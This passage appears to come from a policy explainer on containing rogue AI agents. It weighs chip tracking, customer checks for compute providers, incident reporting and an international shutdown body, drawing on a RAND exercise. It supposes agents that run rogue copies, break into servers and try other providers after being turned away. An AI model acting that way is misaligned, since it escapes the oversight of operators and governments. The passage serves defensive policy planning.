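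| An international body | Coordinate searches and shutdowns across borders, and judge when restrictions can end | None with the power to order either; more than 30 countries back the International AI Safety Report, which assesses evidence but does not direct a response |

Chip tracking would be most useful against large models. It would have to begin before a crisis, because a register that started later would miss the chips already sold. It would do little about small models on gaming computers or household devices, where better security would matter more.

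Customer checks would have to cover small providers as well as the largest cloud companies, since an agent turned away by one could try another. The checks would also burden honest customers and give governments more information about who uses AI. They would not stop an agent that broke into a server instead of renting one, so companies would still need to monitor what ran on their chips.

The EU requires the company that provides a model to report incidents, but that company may never learn that a copy of a model it published openly has gone rogue on someone else's server. The server's owner is more likely to notice, so a reporting system for rogue copies would have to include data centres, internet providers and ordinary businesses.

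An international body would face the hardest political problem, because it would need access to data centres in rival countries and some governments would fear espionage. It could start with a narrower task, such as agreeing in advance whom to call, which machines each country would isolate first, and what evidence would justify reconnecting them. RAND's participants wished these arrangements had been in place before the attack began.
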